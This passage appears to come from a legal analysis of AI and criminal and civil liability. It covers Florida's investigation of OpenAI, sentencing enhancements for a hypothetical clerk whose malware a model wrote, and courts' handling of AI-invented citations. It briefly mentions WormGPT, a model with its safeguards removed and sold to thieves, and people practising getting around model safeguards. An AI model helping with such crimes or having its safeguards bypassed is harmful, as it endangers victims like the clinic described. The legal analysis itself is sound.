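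Few companies would make the concession that publisher made. But a seller that removed a model's safeguards and advertised it to thieves would be in nearly the same position even if it conceded nothing. La Nación's report on Hayashi mentions one such tool, WormGPT.

| Federal rule | Who gets the help | What the helper must know or want | Must the crime happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | A person committing any federal crime | Intends to help the crime succeed, knowing what it involves | Yes, or an attempt |
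| Teaching explosives, by intent | Anyone, including the public | Intends the information to serve a violent crime | No |
| Teaching explosives, by knowledge | A particular person | Knows that this person intends a violent crime | No |
| Material support | A listed foreign terrorist group | Knows that the group is listed or engages in terrorism | No |

### What a company knows

A company is guilty of a federal crime when one of its employees or agents commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company's state of mind comes from its people. A model is not an employee, and no court has held that a company knows what is in a conversation because its model processed it. If nobody at the company read the clerk's messages, a prosecutor has to prove the company's knowledge some other way.

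Developers know that their models sometimes help people they shouldn't, as the computer-based biology trial confirmed. Under Taamneh and Smith & Wesson, this general awareness does not make a company an accomplice to any one user's crime.

Another approach is to count employees' collective knowledge. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, which had failed to report large cash withdrawals, an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Several other courts have resisted the idea when the crime requires a specific intent. Even at its broadest, the idea covers only what people knew, so it doesn't include a conversation on a server that nobody has opened.

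The last is wilful blindness. A defendant who believes that a fact is probably true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, counts as knowing it. The Supreme Court stated this test in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case. A manager who turned off the alerts for one account because of what they might reveal would be avoiding a particular fact, but a company that leaves most conversations unread, to protect privacy or because there are too many, is not.

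If a program flags a conversation as dangerous and nobody reads it, the company has only a score in a database, though a prosecutor could perhaps argue wilful blindness. Once an employee reads the conversation, the company knows about a specific person's plan and may still have time to withdraw, which is the kind of knowledge Rosemond requires. Under the ban on teaching explosives, helping with that knowledge can be enough for guilt. For ordinary aiding and abetting, the prosecutor must still prove intent, and the Court has not decided how to prove it against a supplier like the gun seller in the footnote.

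In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people. The alleged attacker had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned the account months earlier. OpenAI's systems had flagged the messages and staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided not to, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). After the ban, the user opened a second account undetected.

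OpenAI would probably not be an accomplice under American law. It stopped helping the person its staff knew about when it banned the first account, and apparently nobody at the company recognised that person on the second account. Not calling the police is a failure to act, and federal law imposes no general duty to report a crime that somebody is planning. OpenAI would have faced a much greater legal risk if it had kept the first account open.

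These rules give companies a reason not to read conversations, because a company can later be shown to have known about any conversation an employee read. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes only the worst of that incentive. To get companies to read more, a legislature would have to create a duty to act on what they find, or protect companies that act on it.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

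On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. According to Uthmeier, Ikner asked what gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention.

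Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI relies on a theory of aiding and abetting. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal to it, and quotes Uthmeier's view that ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person". OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson told NPR that the chatbot gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. The company also contacted law enforcement after the shooting to share information about the account.

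Uthmeier's comparison assumes a person on the other end of the screen who could have understood the questions, and that would be the hardest point to prove. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper must have had a conscious intent that the crime take place. A librarian who answered one question about ammunition would have no such intent. A friend who heard all the questions in one afternoon, understood them and kept answering might, and a jury could infer it from the sequence. Unless a real person at OpenAI saw the questions, no one at the company could have had that intent.

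OpenAI's argument about public sources doesn't settle the matter either. It would count for more in a civil suit, where help has to be substantial, than in a criminal case, where a little help given with the required intent is enough. Its denial that ChatGPT encouraged anything is more relevant, but that too describes the model's conduct and not what any employee intended.

The subpoena suggests that the prosecutors understand the difficulty. They asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm and on reporting crimes, going back to March 2024, and for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates. Uthmeier told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Only "who knew what" fits aiding and abetting easily. What someone should have done is the language of negligence, and Mondaq's *Florida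 weighs criminal liability for developers* similarly says that misuse a developer could not foresee, and took reasonable precautions against, would be left to civil or regulatory law.

By September 2026 the office had widened its inquiry to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had also used ChatGPT. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described the investigation that month as ongoing. Uthmeier won a full term in November, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Uthmeier Defeats Rodriguez To Win Full Term*. He has said he is unsure whether OpenAI is criminally liable. *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027.

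Uthmeier is also asking for a new law that would make any company with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment or safety settings criminally liable if its product took part in a crime. The company could face fines, payments to victims or suspension of its business in the state. The legislature is unlikely to consider the proposal before March 2027. The rule would appeal to prosecutors because they would not have to prove that anyone had read the conversation, but it would also punish companies for crimes nobody there knew about. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive in a separate civil case.

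### The clerk, the deployer and the developer

The clerk is guilty of the main computer offence if the conversations, the choice of the clinic and the sending of the file show an intent to do damage. Not understanding the code is not a defence. If the program had failed, the clerk could still face a charge of attempt. In Japan, under the approach taken in Hayashi's case, writing the program with that purpose would have been enough for a conviction.

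The developer is the least likely of the three to be guilty. It supplied a model to another firm, as a gunmaker supplies a distributor, and may not know who the clerk is. A prosecutor would need to show that an employee knew of the plan and wanted to help it, or at least that the deployer was so openly criminal that supplying it amounted to joining in the crime.

Whether the firm that sold the chat service is guilty depends on what its staff had read. If nobody had opened the clerk's conversations, the firm is in the position of the companies in Taamneh. But if a reviewer had read a message naming the clinic, understood it, and left the account open because the subscription was paid up, the firm would have known of the crime in time to stop helping. Prosecutors could ask a jury to infer intent from that, and the firm would answer, with some support from Smith & Wesson, that indifference is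 not intent. No federal teaching offence covers malicious software, so the case would depend on whether the jury found intent. If the clerk had been asking how to build a bomb for the clinic, the firm could be convicted on the reviewer's knowledge alone.

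## Sentencing an offender whose skill came from a model

An offender's skill hardly affects guilt but can lengthen the sentence. US federal judges can raise the offence level if the offender used a special skill, and raise it again if the offence involved sophisticated means, which covers especially complex or intricate conduct. A clerk who sent a clinic a program that a model wrote might get both increases, one or neither.

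### How a guideline range is built

A judge begins with the guideline for the type of crime, which sets a base offence level. The judge adds levels for facts specific to that type of crime, such as the amount of money lost, and then adjusts for factors that can apply to almost any crime, such as an increase for obstructing justice. A defendant who accepts responsibility, usually by pleading guilty, gets a reduction. The judge then uses a table to convert the final level into a range of months, which rises with the defendant's criminal record. The table groups criminal records into six categories, and category I is for people with little or no record.

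The case of Justin Petersen, a self-taught hacker, shows how the numbers add up. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Justin Tanner Petersen* (1996), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts how he broke into credit agencies' computers to get the information he needed to order fraudulent cards. He also helped rig a radio station's phone-in contests by taking over its telephone lines. Later, while a fugitive, he phoned two bomb threats to a finance company and transferred $150,000 out of it during the evacuation. The trial judge calculated his offence level like this:

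| Item | Levels |
|---|---|
| Base level for fraud | 6 |
| Loss of more than $200,000 | +8 |
| More than minimal planning | +2 |
| Use of a special skill | +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +2 |
| Offending while on bail | +3 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | −3 |
| Help to the prosecution | −2 |
| Total | 18 |

The guideline range for offense level 18 and criminal history category III was 33 to 41 months, and the judge chose 41. Without the two-level increase for special skill, the range would have been 27 to 33 months.

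The ranges have been advisory since a Supreme Court decision in 2005. A judge still has to calculate the range, but may then go above or below it after weighing general factors such as the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others. In November 2025 the Commission removed the manual's own list of reasons for departing from a range, so a judge who thinks that skill from a model deserves a different sentence must now rely on those general factors.

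### Special skill and false credentials

Section 3B1.3 of the manual adds two levels for special skill, meaning a skill that the public lacks and that usually requires substantial education, training or licensing. Prosecutors have to show only that the increase is more likely than not to apply. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains two limits in its guide to computer crimes. A judge cannot add the levels if the base level or another increase for that type of crime already accounts for the skill. An offender who gets extra levels for leading other people in the crime cannot get two more for special skill alone.

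The section also covers abuse of a position of trust, and a note extends this to impostors who give a victim good reason to believe they hold such a position. The Commission added the note in 1998 because it thought that, from the victim's point of view, an impostor is as culpable as a real professional who betrays a client.

A person with no medical training or skill could get the two-level increase by posing online as a licensed doctor, passing on a model's answers and selling patients a worthless treatment. But the note does not apply to the clerk, because the clinic never believed anything about the clerk's qualifications. A novice can therefore get the increase more easily for claiming to be an expert than for doing an expert's work.

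### People who taught themselves

The Ninth Circuit upheld Petersen's increase even though he had no formal training. The word "usually" in the definition leaves room for people who teach themselves, and the judges thought his skills comparable to those of the pilots, lawyers and chemists the Commission lists as examples. They had more trouble with a requirement from their earlier cases that the skill be "pre-existing" and "legitimate". They thought the rule was meant for someone like a successful programmer who turns to crime, not a thief whose knowledge of alarms might one day get him a job in security. Petersen qualified because he had used his computer skills while working for a private investigation agency and, while on bail, had advised companies on keeping hackers out.

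Other appeals courts have required less. In 1994 the Second Circuit upheld the increase for a man named Lavin, who had no special training in electronics but installed equipment in cash machines that let him read account numbers and withdraw money. Prochner, the self-taught man who broke into websites' order logs, also rewrote scripts and downloaded tools for checking whether card numbers were valid. The First Circuit upheld his increase and declined to go as far as the Ninth Circuit had in a later case that limited Petersen's. It had already held in 1997, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Noah* (1998), that the increase needs no formal training and does not depend on how complex the task is.

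The Sixth Circuit upheld the increase in 2014 for Reichert, who had attended a vocational programme in high school, built his own computers and modified game consoles to defeat their copy protection. The court required self-taught skills to be "particularly sophisticated" and found that people of average ability could not have duplicated his. Copyright cases also have their own rule, which depends on what the defendant did. A note to the copyright guideline (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2001) made the increase mandatory if the defendant broke a technical lock to access the protected work.

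The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in 2019. Lord had pleaded guilty in a case about an unregistered bitcoin business and a drug conspiracy. A witness called him a "very intelligent computer skills set-type person", and he knew how to use markets on the dark web, which ordinary search engines do not reach. The court found that his skills did not come close to Petersen's and that he had no education, training or licence in them, so it sent the case back for a new sentence.

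### A copied website

The closest precedent for skill that comes from a tool is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lee* (2002). Kent Lee, who owned a video rental store in Honolulu, registered a web address nearly identical to the Honolulu Marathon's, copied the marathon's site onto his own server and added an entry form in Japanese. The official race fee was $65, and Lee charged $165 for a package that included transport, a meal and a tour. Seventeen people tried to register. Lee pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the trial judge raised his offense level by two for his computer skills.

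Much of the evidence was about how hard the copying had been. The creator of the real site testified that Lee could have done most of it with off-the-shelf software and *FrontPage 98 for Dummies*. But that software would have left an identifying line in the files, and there was none. Lee could also have copied the 130 pages one at a time with a text editor, but he would then have had to rebuild the site's folder structure. The entry form needed a small program, called a script, to store the card details. Writing a script from scratch would have taken significant expertise, but Lee could have downloaded one and adapted it.

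The trial judge never decided which method Lee had used or whether an expert had helped him. The appeals court said it didn't matter, because either way his sophistication was "nothing like Petersen's". It reversed the increase, which had raised his sentencing range from 6–12 months to 10–16 and required some time in prison.

The court read the definition as a two-part test. The public must lack the skill, and the skill must usually require substantial education, training or licensing. The judges reasoned that rarity alone proves little, since nearly every occupation involves something that outsiders cannot do. They relied partly on Godman, a Sixth Circuit case about a counterfeiter who used a scanner, an inkjet printer and a commercial page-design program that he had learned in a week. The Sixth Circuit looked at how hard a skill is to acquire, and expected months or years of training or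 the equivalent in self-study.

Lee helps the clerk, because the defendant there may have used a script that took real expertise to write, and the court did not treat having the script as having the expertise. But the court also thought that the whole job, even done by hand, fell well short of professional work. It therefore did not have to decide how to treat an amateur who produces something that otherwise only a professional could have made, which is the clerk's situation if the program was any good.

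### Whether a borrowed skill counts

The argument for no increase is that the skill was never the clerk's. Section 3B1.3 applies to a special skill that "the defendant" used, and the Ninth Circuit requires that skill to have existed before the crime. Even an offender's own ability may not count. In *US v. Liang* (2004), a casino card-cheating case summarised by FindLaw, the same court held that extraordinary eyesight is not a special skill, because a special skill requires substantial training or education. It had also reversed an increase for Harper, a robber who had worked for a bank and a cash-machine service company. She knew that leaving her cash in the machine would shut it down and bring technicians who would open it. Her knowledge was rare and made the robbery possible, but it was not comparable to the skill of a pilot or a chemist.

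The guidelines hold defendants responsible for acts they command or procure, so a thief who hires a safecracker is responsible for opening the safe. A prosecutor could argue that the same principle covers a model's skill, but the principle attributes acts to a defendant, and a special skill is an ability. Petersen offers the prosecutor a better argument. The court said that a skill that lets someone victimise others more effectively may call for a greater deterrent, even if society never invested in teaching it. On that view, the clerk is as dangerous as a trained programmer and needs as much deterring. That is a good reason for the Commission to write a new rule, but the present rule still concerns the defendant's own skill.

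The clerk's biggest risk is that a judge will infer self-education from displayed skill, as in Prochner's case. A judge who sees only the finished program may conclude that whoever sent it must have learned how to write it. The clerk's conversations with the chat service would rebut that if they show the model writing the code and the clerk pasting in error messages. A clerk who deleted them would be in a weaker position. The Ninth Circuit, for one, defers to trial judges on whether particular abilities amount to a special skill, so the trial judge's view matters a great deal.

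If the model's expertise does not count, a prosecutor might argue that using the model well is itself a special skill. Some people get much more from these systems than others, and a few have spent years learning how. A security engineer who tests models for a living and then uses that experience to steal would fit the rule well, since the skill is legitimate, came before the crime and took a long time to acquire. An ordinary user would not fit it, because the skill takes them too little time to acquire. Hayashi, the untrained man convicted in Tokyo, had his virus in under six hours, and Godman's week with a page-design program was not enough. The rule would also be hard to apply to someone who has only practised getting around safeguards, because that skill, like a thief's knowledge of alarms, is not clearly legitimate.

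A third possibility is that models expand what the public can do. If anyone can get a working program by asking for it, programming may no longer be a skill that the public lacks, and then even a trained programmer would avoid the increase. The Sixth Circuit's reason for upholding Reichert's increase would be weaker if people of average ability could now match him with a model's help.

The public has gained access to results without gaining the skill, as the trial of consultants with ChatGPT found. A doctor's skill still requires medical school, no matter how many patients consult a chatbot. The baseline argument would therefore succeed only if most people who did a kind of work had never studied it. That may happen sooner for simple programming than for surgery.

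Trained experts have a stronger argument against the increase, which requires that the skill *significantly* helped. The Ninth Circuit takes this to mean that the skill made the crime significantly easier for the defendant. Suppose an accountant asks a model to design a set of false invoices, and a shop clerk could have got the same invoices with the same request. The accountant has a special skill, but it may not have made the crime much easier. If the accountant spotted a mistake that would have alerted an auditor, the skill did make it significantly easier. Some experts could therefore avoid the increase because they used a model, even if the definition of a special skill stays the same. The evidence would again be in their conversations with the model.

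Under the current wording, the clerk should not receive the two-level increase. The increase does not pass to anyone else, because the judge is sentencing only the clerk, and neither company has been convicted of anything.

### Sophisticated means

The rule on sophisticated means depends more on the crime than on the person, so it is a better fit for a novice who used a model. Sophisticated means are "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct in committing or hiding the offence, typically the use of shell companies or offshore accounts. The rule appears in the guideline for theft, property damage and fraud, which also covers most computer crime, and in three tax guidelines. Each adds two offence levels and raises the total to 12 if it is still lower. The money-laundering guideline has a similar increase for "sophisticated laundering".

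Unlike the tax guidelines, the fraud guideline requires that the defendant intentionally engaged in the sophisticated conduct or caused it. If a model added an intricate way of hiding the program without being asked, and the clerk never noticed, the offence was sophisticated but the clerk did not intend that part of it. A clerk who asked for a program that the clinic's staff could not find did intend the hiding, even without understanding how it worked.

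In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed a new definition. According to its *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), members of the public had complained that judges were adding the levels for commonplace technology. The Justice Department had asked the Commission to consider replacing the separate increases with one broader adjustment. The Commission offered two options. One would have created an adjustment available for nearly every federal crime, and the other would have kept the increases where they were and applied the new definition to all of them.

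Under either option, sophisticated means would have meant committing or hiding an offence "with a greater level of complexity than typical" for its kind. An offender could reach that level by "using advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission put two possible limits on that phrase in brackets, to invite comment on both:

- using the technology "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users"
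- using it "in a more specialized, elaborate, or unusual way than an ordinary user would"

Neither limit fits the clerk's case well. Everyday users do not routinely ask a chat service for malicious software, so the first would probably cover anyone who did, however simple the request. The limit on specialised or elaborate use is closer to a test of technique, and a clerk who typed ordinary sentences into an ordinary service would have a good defence. But the word "unusual" creates the same problem, because using a chat service to attack a clinic is unusual however it is done. Both limits risk treating the criminal purpose as a sophisticated method, although the conviction already punishes that purpose.

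What counts as a typical offence would also change over time. The first people to use models for fraud would look sophisticated, but once most fraudsters used them, the method would be typical and the increase would no longer apply. The proposal set no level of complexity for any offence, and the Commission asked commenters whether it should.

Defence lawyers object that sophistication does not measure blame. The usual reply is that an elaborate scheme shows planning, and planning shows determination. That was reasonable when the offender had to do the elaborate part. A model can turn one sentence into an intricate program, so intricacy is now less reliable evidence of how long anyone thought about the crime. A person who spends months winning a widow's confidence and then asks her for a cheque may be more to blame than the clerk, though the method is simple. The objection is weaker if the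 increased sentence is meant to deter crimes that are hard to detect, because a well-hidden program is hard to detect whoever wrote it.

### What the Commission adopted

Amending the guidelines takes at least four votes, and on 16 April 2026 the Commission used them for other things. The transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026) records votes to adopt seven amendments:

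- penalties for substances related to fentanyl
- higher money thresholds, to account for inflation
- a single guideline for defendants convicted on several counts
- the deletion of 26 increases and reductions that judges had not applied in five years
- a clearer statement of sentencing options
- responses to recent legislation
- technical corrections

The Commission did not vote on the sophisticated means proposal. The law firm Steptoe reports that the Commission also did not vote on several other large proposals, including a loss table with half as many steps and a reduction for rehabilitation after the offence. The Commission would not return to them in that year's cycle. The amendments it adopted took effect on 1 November 2026, and the old definition of sophisticated means remains in force.

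### The clerk's sentence

The clerk was convicted of intentionally damaging a protected computer and has a record clean enough for criminal history category I. Because nobody was hurt, the maximum sentence is ten years, and the base offence level is 6. The clinic's $400,000 loss adds 12 levels under the new table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). A conviction for this offence adds four more, for a total of 22.

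The inflation adjustment doesn't help the clerk, because the clinic's $400,000 loss is above both the old 12-level threshold of $250,000 and the new one of $350,000. A $300,000 loss would have added 12 levels under the old table and would add 10 now.

| Increases applied | Offence level | Range after a trial | Range after an early guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 41–51 months | 30–37 months |
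| Special skill or sophisticated means | 24 | 51–63 months | 37–46 months |
| Both | 26 | 63–78 months | 46–57 months |

The last column assumes the full three-level reduction for accepting responsibility. A first offender with no criminal history points may also qualify for a two-level reduction, which would cancel one of the increases. That reduction isn't available if the crime caused substantial financial hardship. The four-level increase becomes six levels if the offence substantially disrupted critical infrastructure, meaning systems vital to areas such as public health or the economy. Disrupting one clinic probably wouldn't qualify, but disrupting a regional hospital network might.

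A judge can apply both increases to the same conduct. Under the manual's general instructions, increases add up unless a provision specifies otherwise, even if one act triggers both. In the manual's example, shooting a police officer during a robbery can add levels for both the injury and the victim's official status. The note on sophisticated means forbids double counting only with the increase for obstructing justice.

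A defence lawyer would point to the limit in section 3B1.3 and argue that an increase for sophistication already includes the skill. The argument is plausible if writing the program was the only sophisticated conduct, but it fails if the clerk also routed payments through shell companies, which is sophisticated without any programming. The Commission's option for a general adjustment would have settled the matter in the defendant's favour by barring the sophistication increase if it rested only on the conduct behind the special-skill increase. That protection was dropped with the rest of the proposal.

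The clerk's offense level is most likely 22, or 24 if the conversations include a request to make the program hard to find. The case for the special-skill increase is weak, and the case for the sophisticated-means increase is also weak without such a request. Either increase adds 10 to 12 months after a trial. The loss has a much larger effect, and the novice's ignorance doesn't reduce it, because in computer cases the commentary counts a victim's reasonable costs and lost revenue whether or not the offender could have foreseen them. So a clerk who expected to inconvenience the clinic for an afternoon gets the same 12 levels as an expert who planned for it to lose $400,000.

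### A penalty for using AI

Some officials and legislators would rather punish the use of AI directly, which would remove the need to argue about whose skill it was. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, compared AI to a gun because both can make a crime more dangerous. She said prosecutors would seek longer sentences when the misuse of AI made an offence significantly more dangerous, and would ask for changes to the sentencing guidelines if the existing increases proved inadequate. In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which proposed higher maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering when the offender used AI.

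Raising the maximum sentence does little in a case like the clerk's. The top of the clerk's highest range is 78 months, well below the ten-year limit that already applies. A higher maximum mostly affects the few offenders whose ranges reach the limit. It can also raise the base offense level for fraud and computer damage from 6 to 7, if the new maximum is 20 years or more.

An increase in the offence level would affect nearly everyone it covered, and the Commission is considering one for drones. In the 2025 Safer Skies Act, Congress told the Commission to raise the ranges substantially for all offences that involve a drone. At the April meeting the Commission published a draft that would add levels to any such offence, in tiers, and it took comments until 18 June. It is usually easy to establish whether an offender used a drone, but AI use is harder to define because AI is built into search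 engines, word processors and email. A rule that covered any use of AI would treat a thief who used it to correct the spelling in a threatening letter like one who had a model write the whole fraud.

About a dozen guidelines already add levels when the offender used a computer or an online service. In a 2012 report, the Commission found that the increase for using a computer applied in more than nine out of ten cases under its main guideline for possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images. An increase that applies to nearly everyone lengthens sentences without separating worse offenders from others. Using AI is likely to become as common as using a computer.

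A narrower rule could borrow the test from section 3B1.3 and apply only if AI *significantly* helped to commit or hide the crime. It would exclude the corrected spelling but cover the clerk, whether or not the skill was the clerk's own. It would also cover a trained programmer who used a model to attack fifty clinics in the time it used to take to attack one. But the loss table already adds levels for the damage to all fifty, so the new increase would have to punish something else, such as a crime that was harder to detect or an attack that failed only by luck. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the model contributed, and an offender who ran a downloaded model at home may have left no record of the conversations.

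## Judging the care taken by users, professionals and firms

The clinic can sue for its $400,000 without waiting for the clerk to be convicted. It hardly has to discuss care in a suit against the clerk, who meant to do damage. But if it sues anyone who harmed it unintentionally, it usually has to prove negligence, and the outcome then depends on how much care the law expects of that person or firm.

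### Two standards of care

The law requires an ordinary person to act as a reasonable person would in the same position, with little allowance for the defendant's own limits. In Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case of 1837, a farmer ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire. It did, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. The farmer argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court answered that a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be no standard. Beginners are held to the same standard, so a learner driver owes the same care as any other driver.

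Professional work carries a higher standard of care. Section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires anyone who undertakes to provide services in a profession or trade to use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have. This applies even to people without a diploma. A shop clerk who uses a model to draw up wills for customers without disclosing a lack of training may have to meet a lawyer's standard. The section makes an exception for people who say they have less skill, so the ordinary standard probably applies if the clerk tells the customer that a chatbot wrote the will and that a lawyer should read it.

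Under Section 289, courts judge a defendant as a reasonable person with ordinary knowledge, even if he lacks it, and with any extra knowledge he happens to have. Suppose a man asks a chat service how to cut down a dead ash tree, and the answer warns that ash trees killed by beetles turn brittle and can break without warning. Few people know that, but he does once he has read it. If the tree falls on a neighbour, a court can judge him as someone who knew, even though the knowledge came from a model. He still doesn't have a tree surgeon's skill, and the professional standard would not apply to him, because he is cutting down his own tree and not selling a service.

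A conversation log cannot prove that a user took in a warning, as the British medical trial showed. But someone who skims past a warning about dangerous work has a poor excuse, because a reasonable person reads the instructions.

Oddly, this rule leaves the man who asked a model worse off in court than a neighbour who felled the same kind of tree without asking. The difference would disappear if judges came to expect people to ask, as they already expect them to read the label on weedkiller. At least for health questions, it is too early to expect that, because people using models did so poorly in the medical trial.

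A user who believes an AI's wrong answer is harder to judge. Judges have seen this most often in court filings.

### People who represent themselves

In Haines v. Kerner (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held papers written by a prisoner without a lawyer to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". The usual reason is that people who represent themselves have no legal training. Judges look for a valid claim behind clumsy wording, and they often forgive mistakes for which they would hold a lawyer responsible.

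*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. After allowing for false alarms, it estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints not on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting.

Some defence lawyers think courts' traditional leniency toward people who represent themselves is no longer appropriate. Colbert (2026) describes in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* a growing number of filings that looked professional but were legally unsound, and the law firm Akerman suggests that courts may respond by becoming less lenient. But a model can make a filing look professional without training its author. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that members of the public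 usually have no experience of the legal problem and cannot tell whether an answer about it is plausible.

The most considered ruling so far came from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, in January 2026. Solomon Jones, who was suing local authorities in Illinois over his arrests, had filed a brief that attributed invented quotations to two real cases. He denied using AI. In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, Judge Scudder (2026) doubted him, partly because the brief was far more polished than those the court usually sees from people without lawyers. The court still imposed no penalty, because it had no reason to think that Jones had misled it on purpose or that he had the training or resources to check citations. It also gave him the chance to continue his case.

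Judges will probably keep reading filings by people without lawyers generously, even when AI drafts them. Generous reading helps judges find a real claim in a badly written complaint, and a well-organised complaint needs less of it. Judges are less patient with invented citations. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who files a paper, with or without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as they know after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". Scudder wrote that this inquiry is different for people without lawyers, but that they too must read what they file and take reasonable care. An Indiana appeals court was stricter. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*, it accepted that such people often lack lawyers' research tools but still held them to the same standards as lawyers.

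In practice, most people who represent themselves in court get a warning when they file material that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about such material. Fifty consecutive entries, dated from 22 April to 6 May 2026, include 28 about people representing themselves, and none of those lists a fine. Of the 18 entries about lawyers, nine list a monetary penalty, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar pattern among New York's state judges.

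People without lawyers have paid in some cases:

- In December 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ordered Paul Kimmel to pay $2,900. She had warned him in August to verify his citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).
- In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma fined Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher, $500. The school district he was suing had asked for $7,000. He argued that the fine ignored the leniency owed to people without lawyers, but he failed to get it overturned, as Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports. Before the fine he had spent $1,800 on a course about hallucination and ethical AI.
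- A Missouri appeals court imposed $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that relied on invented cases, as Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, recounts.

Other penalties cost no money but can do more damage. An Iowa appeals court treated arguments as abandoned because the legal authority cited for them did not exist. In *Prescott v. Beall* (2025), a federal judge in Maine made one man state in every future filing that he had checked each citation. A judge in Arizona told another man to redraft his complaint without AI, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025).

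The rule on superior knowledge explains the pattern fairly well. Someone who has never heard that models invent cases may be making an honest mistake by citing one, but doing it again after a judge's warning is careless. General notices may eventually have the same effect as a judge's warning, but on everyone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) announces a no-tolerance policy for both lawyers and people without lawyers. Lacking research tools is also a weaker excuse than it was, since the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that shows whether a cited case exists.

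In these cases, the user remains responsible. The developer pays nothing, and the opposing party pays much of the cost of answering the filings, although the insurer Nippon Life is trying to recover that cost from OpenAI.

### Lawyers and the duty to check

Lawyers can use an AI model, but they are responsible for what it writes. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. A New York State court repeated this passage in a 2025 decision. In 2024 the American Bar Association told lawyers, in Formal Opinion 512, to review a model's output carefully before relying on it.

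By late November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

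The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered. But a database of court decisions can include only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about, and invented cases are the easiest errors to notice.

Hicks sorts the mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A free lookup shows that a cited case doesn't exist, and a paid database shows that a later court overturned a real one. Somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the point. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice that the brief concedes a point the client didn't need to concede. Even the strongest models sometimes make that last kind of mistake. So as models stop inventing cases, the errors that remain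 are the ones that take the most expertise to find.

A specialised legal tool does not remove the duty. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that leading legal research systems gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Courts also fined some lawyers who had used products from LexisNexis and CoCounsel, according to Charlotin's entries for April 2026.

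Fines protect the court and, indirectly, the other side. A client who lost because of an invented case would have to sue the lawyer for malpractice, where section 299A sets the standard of care. Checking that a cited case exists is a basic task for a competent lawyer, so the carelessness would be easy to prove. The client would usually also have to show that a proper brief would have won.

### Doctors who follow or ignore a model

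A doctor who treats a patient with a model's advice can go wrong by following it or by ignoring it. The legal test in both cases is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done with the same information, so neither is automatically negligent. American juries decide this after hearing expert witnesses for each side. They once looked mainly to what doctors customarily did, but the test has since become more flexible.

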